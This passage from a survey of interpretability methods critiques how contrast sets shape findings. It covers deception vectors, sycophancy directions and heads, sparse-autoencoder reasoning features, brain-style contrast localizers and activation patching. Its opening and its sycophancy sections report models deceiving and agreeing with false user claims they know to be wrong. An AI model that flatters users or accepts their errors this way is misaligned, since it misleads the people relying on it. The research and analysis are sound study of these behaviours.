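The two kinds of vector pointed in partly similar directions when Luikham took them from the reply tokens, with cosine similarities at layer 35 of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, where the best steering vectors came from, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token was only 53% accurate. The shared direction in the replies is therefore weak evidence that the steering vectors act through a common mechanism, although Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the similarities may differ.

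## Sycophancy and the choice of comparison answers

A language model can give a false answer without being told to if the user has already suggested one. This is a form of sycophancy, which also includes flattery. The positive half of a contrast set for sycophancy might consist of replies that accept a user's mistake. For the negative half, a researcher could choose replies that correct the mistake, replies that agree with a user who is right, or replies to a user who has stated no opinion. Steering methods find different layers and attention heads depending on this choice.

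### Four answers to one sum

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct. One of the paper's examples is the subtraction 18 − 12.

| User's claim | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 6 (right) | "6": genuine agreement | "5": incorrect disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 5 (wrong) | "5": sycophantic agreement | "6": correct disagreement |

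A researcher can compare sycophantic agreement with any of the other three cells.

| Negative texts | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disagreement | the user's wrong claim | agreement, truth of the answer |
| Genuine agreement | agreement | truth of the claim, truth of the answer |
| Incorrect disagreement | the model's false answer | agreement, truth of the claim |

Every comparison changes two of the three properties, because any two determine the third. Including a second wrong answer would avoid this. If the user says 5 and the model replies 4, both are wrong, as in sycophantic agreement, but the model disagrees with the user. Comparing that reply with "5" changes only whether the model agrees, apart from the digit itself.

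### Different negatives, different layers

Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets, one of simple sums and eight of short factual statements, for example about which country a city is in. They kept only items that the model knew, meaning that in a neutral prompt the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as likely as the next best and appeared in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. They also studied *sycophantic praise* by adding remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the answer was correct. For each behaviour they computed a difference of means at the end of the reply, then found the main direction that the nine datasets shared.

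In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. Praise was separable by layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement. Steering began to have an effect around layer 20. The geometry was similar in four other models.

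Classification errors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 show how this affects the choice of layer. In layers 5 to 20, classification using the directions mislabeled only 24 of 10,000 sycophantic replies as disagreement but 4,213 as genuine agreement. Its accuracy in separating sycophantic from genuine agreement was 53%, barely better than guessing, compared with 93% in layers 65 to 80. A researcher using the same sycophantic replies as positives would therefore find a strong signal in early layers if the negatives were disagreements, but only in later layers if they were genuine agreements.

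The choice of heads also depends on the negatives. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They copied each head's output from a run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Heads both before and after layer 17 had large effects.

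A second comparison separated the early heads from the late ones. Chen and colleagues removed the opinion and swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model had a good reason to change its letter. The late heads mattered here too, and their effects in the two comparisons were closely correlated (0.85), so they probably retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. The early heads' effects were only weakly correlated (0.26), and some of these heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Switching off a small set of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly.

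Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, instead compared wrong opinions with correct ones. Both sets of prompts contain an opinion, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the effect of an opinion being present and leaves the effect of whether it is true. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads were also top heads for distinguishing true statements from false ones. Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. Chen and colleagues object that this contrast probably found heads for truthfulness.

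One of Pandey's own controls supports the objection. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also top heads for a factual task that required judging correctness. That number fell to 5 when the task no longer required it. Silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Silencing the heads that Chen and colleagues found lowers it, though a researcher could call either set "the sycophancy heads". Pandey's figures come from a smaller model than any that Chen and colleagues tested, but the opposite effects make sense if Chen and colleagues' heads carry the user's opinion and Pandey's carry evidence against it.

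### What a loose case definition pools

Epidemiologists start from a *case definition*, a rule for deciding who counts as having the disease. A loose definition can pool conditions with different causes. For example, blood-thinning drugs make strokes caused by clots less likely and strokes caused by bleeding more likely. Suppose 20% of healthy controls take such a drug, compared with 15% of patients with clots and 40% of patients with bleeding. If 80% of strokes come from clots, then 20% of all stroke patients take the drug (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%), the same share as among the controls. A study that pooled all strokes would find no association, although the drug affects the risk of both kinds.

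In a study of bleeding strokes, the control group determines which causes the study can find. Comparing patients with healthy people would reveal high blood pressure as a cause, but comparing them with clot stroke patients would largely hide it, because high blood pressure contributes to both kinds of stroke. Similarly, contrasting sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement hides whatever the two share.

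Sycophancy is loosely defined, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fragmented construct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the behaviours that researchers have measured under this name: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and accepting how they frame a request for advice. The paper's main comparison is between an AI that affirms users and a neutral one. If the comparison were instead with an AI that challenged users, any effects of being challenged would be mixed with the effects of affirmation.

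Many researchers still extract a single direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) builds one from an established set of sycophancy tests and uses it to judge which training datasets strengthen the behaviour. If the direction combines agreement, falsehood and praise, a dataset could score highly because of any of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that such vectors can still steer well because a difference of means from pooled examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the pool. Successful steering is therefore little evidence that the definition of sycophancy covers only one behaviour.

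### Whether the two kinds of agreement are separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement have distinct representations. Their contrast set leaves room for a simpler explanation. They contrasted each behaviour with all the others together, so the direction for sycophantic agreement is the average sycophantic reply minus the average of everything else. Suppose that agreement, a true answer and a correct user each contribute one vector to the activation ($a$, $t$ and $c$), which is added when the property is present and subtracted when it is absent. Then

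$$h_{\text{genuine}} = \mu + a + t + c, \qquad h_{\text{sycophantic}} = \mu + a - t - c.$$

If the four cells are equally large, the two directions are proportional to $a + k$ and $a - k$, where $k = t + c$ is the part related to truth. If $a$ and $k$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the directions is

$$\frac{|a|^2 - |k|^2}{|a|^2 + |k|^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.99 when $k$ is 7% as long as $a$, and 0.07 when $k$ is 93% as long. So if a single agreement signal stayed the same while information about truth grew stronger, that would produce the reported change between the early layers and layer 25. At a cosine of 0.07, agreement would still account for slightly more than half of each direction's squared length.

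Pooling genuine agreements and disagreements as negatives also makes the detection scores harder to interpret. A direction that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the disagreements, which make up two thirds of the negatives, and level with the genuine agreements. Its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. The reported scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 are therefore not evidence of a signal specific to sycophancy, and Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute them to a general agreement signal. The scores above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30 require more than an agreement signal, but adding information about whether the answer is true would be enough.

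The main steering experiment does not settle the matter, because the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones before steering. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic vector, sycophantic agreement rose and genuine agreement barely changed. When they subtracted the genuine vector, genuine agreement fell and sycophantic agreement barely changed. A vector for agreement in general would produce the same results. Adding it would make the model accept false claims but could not raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would make the model reject correct claims but could hardly lower sycophantic agreement, which was already close to zero.

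The knowledge filter caused these extreme starting rates. The filter is reasonable, because a model that doesn't know the answer may simply be taking the user's word for it. But like the filter in the refusal studies, it affects which cases remain, and here it keeps easy items on which the model is hardly ever sycophantic. The sycophantic replies in the contrast set must therefore be mostly prewritten examples rather than replies the model generated. Their activations show how a model represents a repetition of the user's false answer that is already in the text, which may differ from how it comes to repeat one itself.

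Praise raises the same problem, because Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted it themselves. A direction could therefore detect the flattering words without representing any tendency to flatter. They reduced this risk by varying the wording and including neutral remarks with similar grammar, such as "That's a passable question". But they also varied praise independently of agreement, which removes any natural link between the two. The result shows that a model can represent flattering words separately from agreement, but not whether models that flatter on their own also tend to give in.

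### Tests on outside benchmarks

A benchmark based on TruthfulQA is a better test of steering because the model starts far from both limits. Vennemeyer and colleagues applied no knowledge filter to its 2,451 prompts. The table gives the share of Qwen3-30B's replies that showed each kind of agreement.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic vector added | 52.7% | 6.3% |
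| Sycophantic vector subtracted | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Genuine vector added | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Genuine vector subtracted | 49.6% | 5.3% |

A plain agreement vector should have raised both rates, so the two vectors do different things. However, the effects are small given that the steering coefficient was eight times as large as in the main experiment. The results also fit the simpler explanation that both vectors contain the same agreement signal. Adding $a - k$ pushes the model towards agreement and away from the truth. These pushes reinforce each other when the user is wrong and oppose each other when the user is right. Adding $a + k$ pushes the model towards both agreement and the truth, so the pushes reinforce each other when the user is right and oppose each other when the user is wrong. The vectors can therefore control the two behaviours separately even if they share an agreement signal.

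In the second benchmark, SYCON-Bench, a user keeps pressing a false belief for up to five turns. The sycophantic vector made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. Both vectors raised the number of times the model changed its position by nearly the same amount, 0.14 for the sycophantic vector and 0.10 for the genuine one. Vennemeyer and colleagues learned new vectors from this benchmark's own replies, so the test shows that a similar separation can be found there, but not whether the original vectors transfer.

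Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows what can go wrong when the negatives are simply disagreements. Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement in Llama-3-8B, and added the result to make the model less sycophantic. The test presented both sides of each topic. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had accepted both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. It had started above 90% in both groups.

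The vector weakened agreement in general, but much more where the model had no firm answer. Most of the first group were matters of taste, so the gap may reflect the model's certainty more than its sycophancy. With a neutral prompt, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this side effect, because the model already rejected those almost every time.

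### Dividing sycophancy further

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) splits the positive half of the contrast set into *factual sycophancy*, in which a model accepts a false claim it has just corrected, and *opinion sycophancy*, in which it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The models wrote the decisive replies themselves, which avoids the problem of inserted answers. The researchers also controlled for topic, the wording of the user's pushback, the number of turns and average length.

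The steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other also did better in Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91, than in Llama, with 0.61 and 0.70. Whether a single sycophancy vector is reasonable may therefore depend on the model. The cosine comparison is less certain than the probe comparison, because Baez and colleagues chose the steering layer by its effect, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that such similarities can change greatly from layer to layer.

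Separate vectors also worked better in Llama. Without spoiling the replies, Baez and colleagues could lower the rate of opinion sycophancy to 14% with a combined vector and to 7% with two separately weighted ones. For factual sycophancy, the lowest rates were 11% with the combined vector and 9% with the separate ones.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose dividing sycophancy by motive into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B a persona for each of these "modes" and a neutral one, and tested all four on the same 948 social situations. Probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but the persona descriptions differ in every comparison, so the probes may have detected the description. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model judge picked the correct persona 57.8% of the time, with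 an anti-sycophantic persona included as a fifth option.

To rule out the persona text as the explanation, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without personas, and new probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of situation: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or status, or a hostile opponent. This is confounding by indication, since a probe could detect the situation whether or not the model was about to give in. At the same layer, the original probes scored 35% on the new scenarios, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Rescaling each set of activations separately raised accuracy to 58% at layer 18 and gave 82% at layer 22, so the two experiments share some signal. That signal could be the subject matter, since a persona that fears conflict and a scene with an angry colleague are both about conflict.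 Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the separation.

### The same claim from another source

None of these contrast sets includes prompts in which someone other than the user makes the false claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested such prompts on four frontier models. The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert, than when the user proposed it. They followed the user more than an unspecified third party, so the user has some influence. But much of what researchers call sycophancy may be a general readiness to accept information in the prompt.

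Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting 1,000 of them to zero made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share some of their weights but not all. The researchers found no consistent evidence that excessive praise for a user's work, or excessive support for their personal judgements, relies on the same weights.

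## Reasoning features and theory-of-mind units

Researchers often name a component after the contrast that found it. If a unit is more active when a model reads stories about mistaken beliefs than when it reads other stories, they may call it a "theory-of-mind unit". A high rank in the contrast doesn't establish that the unit responds to reasoning about beliefs or that the model uses it for such reasoning, though the name implies both. The unit may instead respond to a word that is common in the mistaken-belief stories, which researchers can check by changing the texts. Or it may track the reasoning accurately without contributing to it, which they can check by removing the unit.

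### Splitting activations into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of *features*, drawn from a much larger set in which nearly all are inactive at any one token. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, give the standard equations. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

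$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ contains the strength of each feature, and the function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the active directions. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

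The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Cheng and colleagues used a variant that limits the number of active features directly by keeping only the strongest. Their SAEs had 65,536 features, and by the end of training at most 20 could be active at a token.

Training an SAE requires no labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature means. To find features for reasoning, they usually compare each feature's activity on reasoning text with its activity on other text.

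### Ranking features by contrast

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure. Their positive texts were 1,000 excerpts from worked solutions to hard maths problems or, in separate runs, from step-by-step answers to general questions. Their negative texts were 1,000 excerpts of ordinary web text. They scored each feature by its highest activation in each excerpt, then compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation.

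The candidate reasoning features were the 100 with the largest $d$ in each of 14 main configurations, which combined a model, a layer and a reasoning collection. The average $d$ of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, which is medium to large by statistical convention.

The two halves of this contrast set differ in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as in reasoning. The excerpts were only 64 tokens long, perhaps 50 words, which leaves little room for a chain of reasoning. Using the highest activation also favours features for single words, since one "wait" can give a whole excerpt a high score. (Ma and colleagues chose it to limit the influence of length and repetition.)

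In the Gemma 3 models, the maths solutions and the general answers shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Chance alone would produce fewer than one shared feature, but the two lists should have been similar if the top features represented reasoning in general.

Ma and colleagues argue that an SAE may favour recurring words even if the activation also contains a signal for reasoning. In their simplified model, an activation has a recurring cue along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning signal varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. Suppose both parts have length 1, the second spreads over 100 directions, and the sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.4$. The penalty then shrinks every coordinate by 0.2 and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared length. The second part's coordinates are typically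 about 0.1 in size, so about 95% become zero and only about 1% of that part's squared length remains.

This shows how the fault could arise, but it assumes that reasoning has no recurring direction of its own, which is close to the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, along with sequences of two or three tokens. They inserted a few of these into 500 excerpts of web text and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens (less than 5% of an excerpt) at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the largest effect for each feature.

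The table shows the results for features chosen with the maths solutions, as percentages of the candidates.

| Model and layer | Large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
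| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Across the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidate features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens, and 23–66% responded strongly. Additional runs with other models and ranking measures widened the first range to 43–96%. In the two older Gemma 2 models, few effects were large, so words alone explain less of what those models' features respond to.

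Keeping the best of eight methods exaggerates the effects somewhat, but with 500 excerpts chance would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2. A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated tokens, so some features may have responded to a sentence being interrupted rather than to the particular words.

When Ma and colleagues used the maths solutions, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B had the fewest token-sensitive features of the main configurations. Even there, the insertions raised the candidate features' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, which closed 94% of the gap to the 558.3 measured on reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, which closed only 36% of the gap to 144.2. A few very active features therefore probably account for much of the rise in the mean.

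### Searching for counterexamples

Some features hardly responded to inserted tokens, and Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini looked at a feature's most activating tokens and excerpts and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- a text without reasoning that nevertheless activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning excerpts;
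- a paraphrase of a strongly activating excerpt that keeps the meaning but brings the activation below 5% of that maximum.

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three of each. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, nor any of the 117 features from three other models.

One feature was active on an arithmetic problem in which Jane gives away 4 of her 7 stickers. The excerpt included phrases such as "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". The feature did not respond to a paraphrase that kept the subtraction but dropped the first-person narration. It did respond to a report by someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply", which contains no reasoning. Wording convincingly explains this feature's activity.

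Other published counterexamples are less clear. One feature was active on instructions for packing china, which explain that the plates need separate wrapping and then list the steps. Gemini classified this as text without reasoning, but a feature for planning should respond to it. In another case, the original excerpt described someone working out which recent advances in AI to discuss, while the paraphrase stated only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The paraphrase removed both the deliberation and the original wording, so it could not show which one the feature had responded to.

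Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and judged the results. Ma and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on features whose meaning is well established, so it is unclear how many of those would pass. None of the 248 features passed, which is good evidence that they do not cleanly isolate reasoning, but some may still respond to more than wording.

### Steering with the top three features

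Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features from the maths solutions. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | No steering | With feature 1053 | With feature 0 | With feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
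| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved accuracy. The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, which does not fit a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A lower score suggests the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because the steering was so strong.

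These results are weak evidence about what the features represent. Even a genuine reasoning feature could damage a model's output at this strength, and the experiment did not include random directions for comparison. Ma and colleagues themselves consider steering an unreliable test, because adding a feature for "wait" might make a model write the word more often and so appear to reflect more.

### Whether word features take part in reasoning

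That example can also support the opposite view. When a model reasons in writing, the words it has already written affect what it writes next. If a feature makes the model write "wait", and the word leads the model to check its last step, the feature contributes to the reasoning even though it represents only a word. Ma and colleagues accept a weaker claim, that wording can be a genuine part of how a model expresses its reasoning. Their conclusions apply only to single features chosen by contrast, and do not rule out features that mix wording with reasoning, or reasoning that many features share.

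Good evidence supports the first step of this argument, from the feature to the word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took features that respond to one word and its variants and set them to zero at every layer of several models. The model's score for the corresponding word fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But the effect depended on how the SAE had been trained. With one family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so the feature was largely unnecessary.

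The second step, from the word to better reasoning, has less support. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three most active features in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model while it was thinking through maths problems. The model's mathematical notation and the layout of its final answers deteriorated. Suppressing one of the features also made the model write longer, more repetitive text with more remarks about its own thinking. They conclude that reasoning and form are tightly coupled. But they chose these features because they were the most active overall, so the model may need them to write any fluent mathematical text.

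A more direct test would remove a "wait" feature and measure accuracy, then repeat the removal but insert the word "wait" where the model would have written it. If accuracy fell in the first case and recovered in the second, the feature would be contributing to the reasoning by making the model write "wait".

### Contrast localizers from brain imaging

Removal is central to a method borrowed from neuroscience. To find the brain regions that process language, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and strings of made-up words, then look for regions that are more active during the sentences. They call this a *contrast localizer*. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long. The paper treats each entry of the activation after each layer as a unit, so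 a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation has 131,072 units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues set to zero the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. This severely damaged language ability in all ten models they tested, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. Given "The quick brown fox", for example, several models produced gibberish without the selective units but finished the sentence correctly without the random ones.

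The method was less successful for other abilities. Units for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe or want, had a specific effect in only four of the ten models, and units for demanding reasoning in only three. Language is an easy test of the method because sentences differ greatly from non-words and a model can hardly do anything without language.

### Removing the top units

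*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) examined theory of mind and mathematical reasoning in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

| Ability | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 10 stories in which a person has a false belief | 10 stories in which a photograph or similar record is out of date |
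| Mathematics | 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 | 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20 |

They averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens of a text and compared the two groups with Welch's $t$-test, which divides the difference between the means by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar U_+ - \bar U_-}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}.$$

They then set 1% of the units to zero, choosing those with the highest $t$ values, those with the lowest, or a random selection. They repeated the random selection 15 times for each model. They measured the loss of accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, two of which included images.

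Removing the top units did not reliably cause more damage than removing the bottom units or random ones. On MATH, a text benchmark that covers topics such as algebra and geometry, removing the bottom units caused significantly more damage than removing the top units or random ones.

Jamaa and colleagues found this surprising because they regarded the bottom units as the least active in the task. But a strongly negative $t$ means that a unit is more active on the negative texts. For mathematics, these units are more active on easy sums than on hard ones, and they may well be useful for arithmetic. Units that are about equally active on both have $t$ values near zero, in the middle of the ranking. The result therefore shows that the ranking fails to put the most important units at the top, but not that irrelevant units matter more.

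The contrasts may also have removed much of what the benchmarks require. Both groups of sums involve addition and subtraction, so the difference between them largely reflects the size of the numbers. Similarly, a false belief and an old photograph both require the reader to keep an outdated state of affairs separate from the current one, so the contrast removes this shared requirement. The remaining differences include people, their names and verbs such as "thinks".

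With only ten stories in each group, chance alone could also fill the top 1% of units. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would have a $t$ value above 2.5 even if no unit truly distinguished the two kinds of story.

### Units from the wrong contrast

A stronger objection to the method is that, on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the top units found with the arithmetic contrast reduced accuracy more than removing those found with the false-belief contrast. A researcher who had tested only the arithmetic units might have called them theory-of-mind units.

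Jamaa and colleagues do not report the reverse test, which would remove the false-belief units and measure performance on mathematics. Without it, we can't tell whether the arithmetic units matter for every task or especially for these stories. They could plausibly matter for every task, since every benchmark asked for the letter of an answer. Removing units that help a model read the options or write a letter would lower its score on any of them.

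The result also doesn't show why the false-belief units mattered less. They may respond to names and mental verbs, in which case the contrast picked up wording. They may track beliefs correctly but have no influence on the answer. Or they may contribute to the answer while other units compensate for their loss. Inserting mental verbs into the photograph stories, as Ma and colleagues inserted tokens into web text, would test the first explanation. Removing larger groups of units that carry the same information could distinguish between the other two.

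Better stimuli give the method somewhat more support. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with four sets of contrasts, 1,400 texts in total. In one set, the positive and negative texts tell the same story about a player whose fair offer appears as 1 euro because of a glitch. The question in the positive text is what the other player believes, and the question in the negative text is how much money that player ends up with, so people and events cannot explain the difference. They removed only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the total, and compared this with removing the same number of units whose $t$ values were closest to zero.

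Averaged over all models and contrasts, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the comparison units did. The difference was small (0.06 on the statistical model's scale, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.11) and came mainly from the contrasts about false beliefs and economic games. A contrast about moral intent was just as closely paired but showed no clear difference, so close pairing alone does not guarantee this effect. Removing the false-belief and economic-game units also impaired the tracking of objects through a series of changes about as much as it impaired theory of mind. These units may therefore support a more general skill that the social tasks also require.

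### Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer

Another option is to include influence on the answer in the ranking itself. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the correct answer. In one pair, a colleague takes credit for someone's work, which causes anger, or helps with a flat tyre, which causes gratitude. They scored each neuron with a method called *attribution patching*:

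$$\text{score}_i = (a_i^{\text{alternative}} - a_i^{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $L$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The derivative estimates how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change $L$. If a neuron's activation differs greatly between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, its derivative and score are both zero. A localizer that ranks units by activation alone could put the same neuron at the top.

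Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
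| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Each group of neurons mattered most for its own kind of task. The social neurons had the smallest effect, but it was still about four times as large on social reasoning as on other tasks. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the pattern. In the experiment by Jamaa and colleagues, by contrast, the false-belief units mattered less for theory of mind than the arithmetic units did.

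Shared vocabulary might explain why tasks of the same kind share neurons, since social tasks mention feelings and physical tasks mention materials. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which can represent such words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation than it appears, because a model that can't solve the tasks may have no consistent neurons for them to share. Han and colleagues also compared how similar the prompts were and found that this similarity did not fully account for the overlap between neurons.

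Their score can also miss important neurons. One of their arithmetic pairs compares 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and both require addition. A neuron that is equally active in both scores zero, however much the model depends on it to add.

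## Name-completion circuits and prompts matched too closely

Prompts as similar as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 may be overmatched, as in the leukaemia study. We can examine this problem in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, using the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Researchers know a good deal about which heads the model uses to complete this sentence, so we can compare those heads with the ones that a pair of prompts reveals.

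### Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers look for such heads with *activation patching*, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. In the first run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researchers save its activations. In the second, it processes a replacement prompt, which is similar but calls for a different answer. In the third, it processes the replacement prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the original prompt.

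Let $L$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The effect of the component is the share of the lost difference that the copy restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means that copying this component alone restores the original answer, and 0 means that copying it makes no difference. Researchers can also copy from the replacement run into the original one to see which components break the answer. Han and colleagues ranked neurons using attribution patching, a fast approximation of this procedure.

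Patching locates components and steering adds a direction to the activations, but both depend on a contrast between texts. If a component has the same activation on both texts, patching it has no effect, and it contributes nothing to a difference-of-means steering vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or indicate that a country's name should come next.

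### How GPT-2 small finds the remaining name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model scored the correct name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The researchers traced this ability to a *circuit*, a set of connected components that performs a task. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

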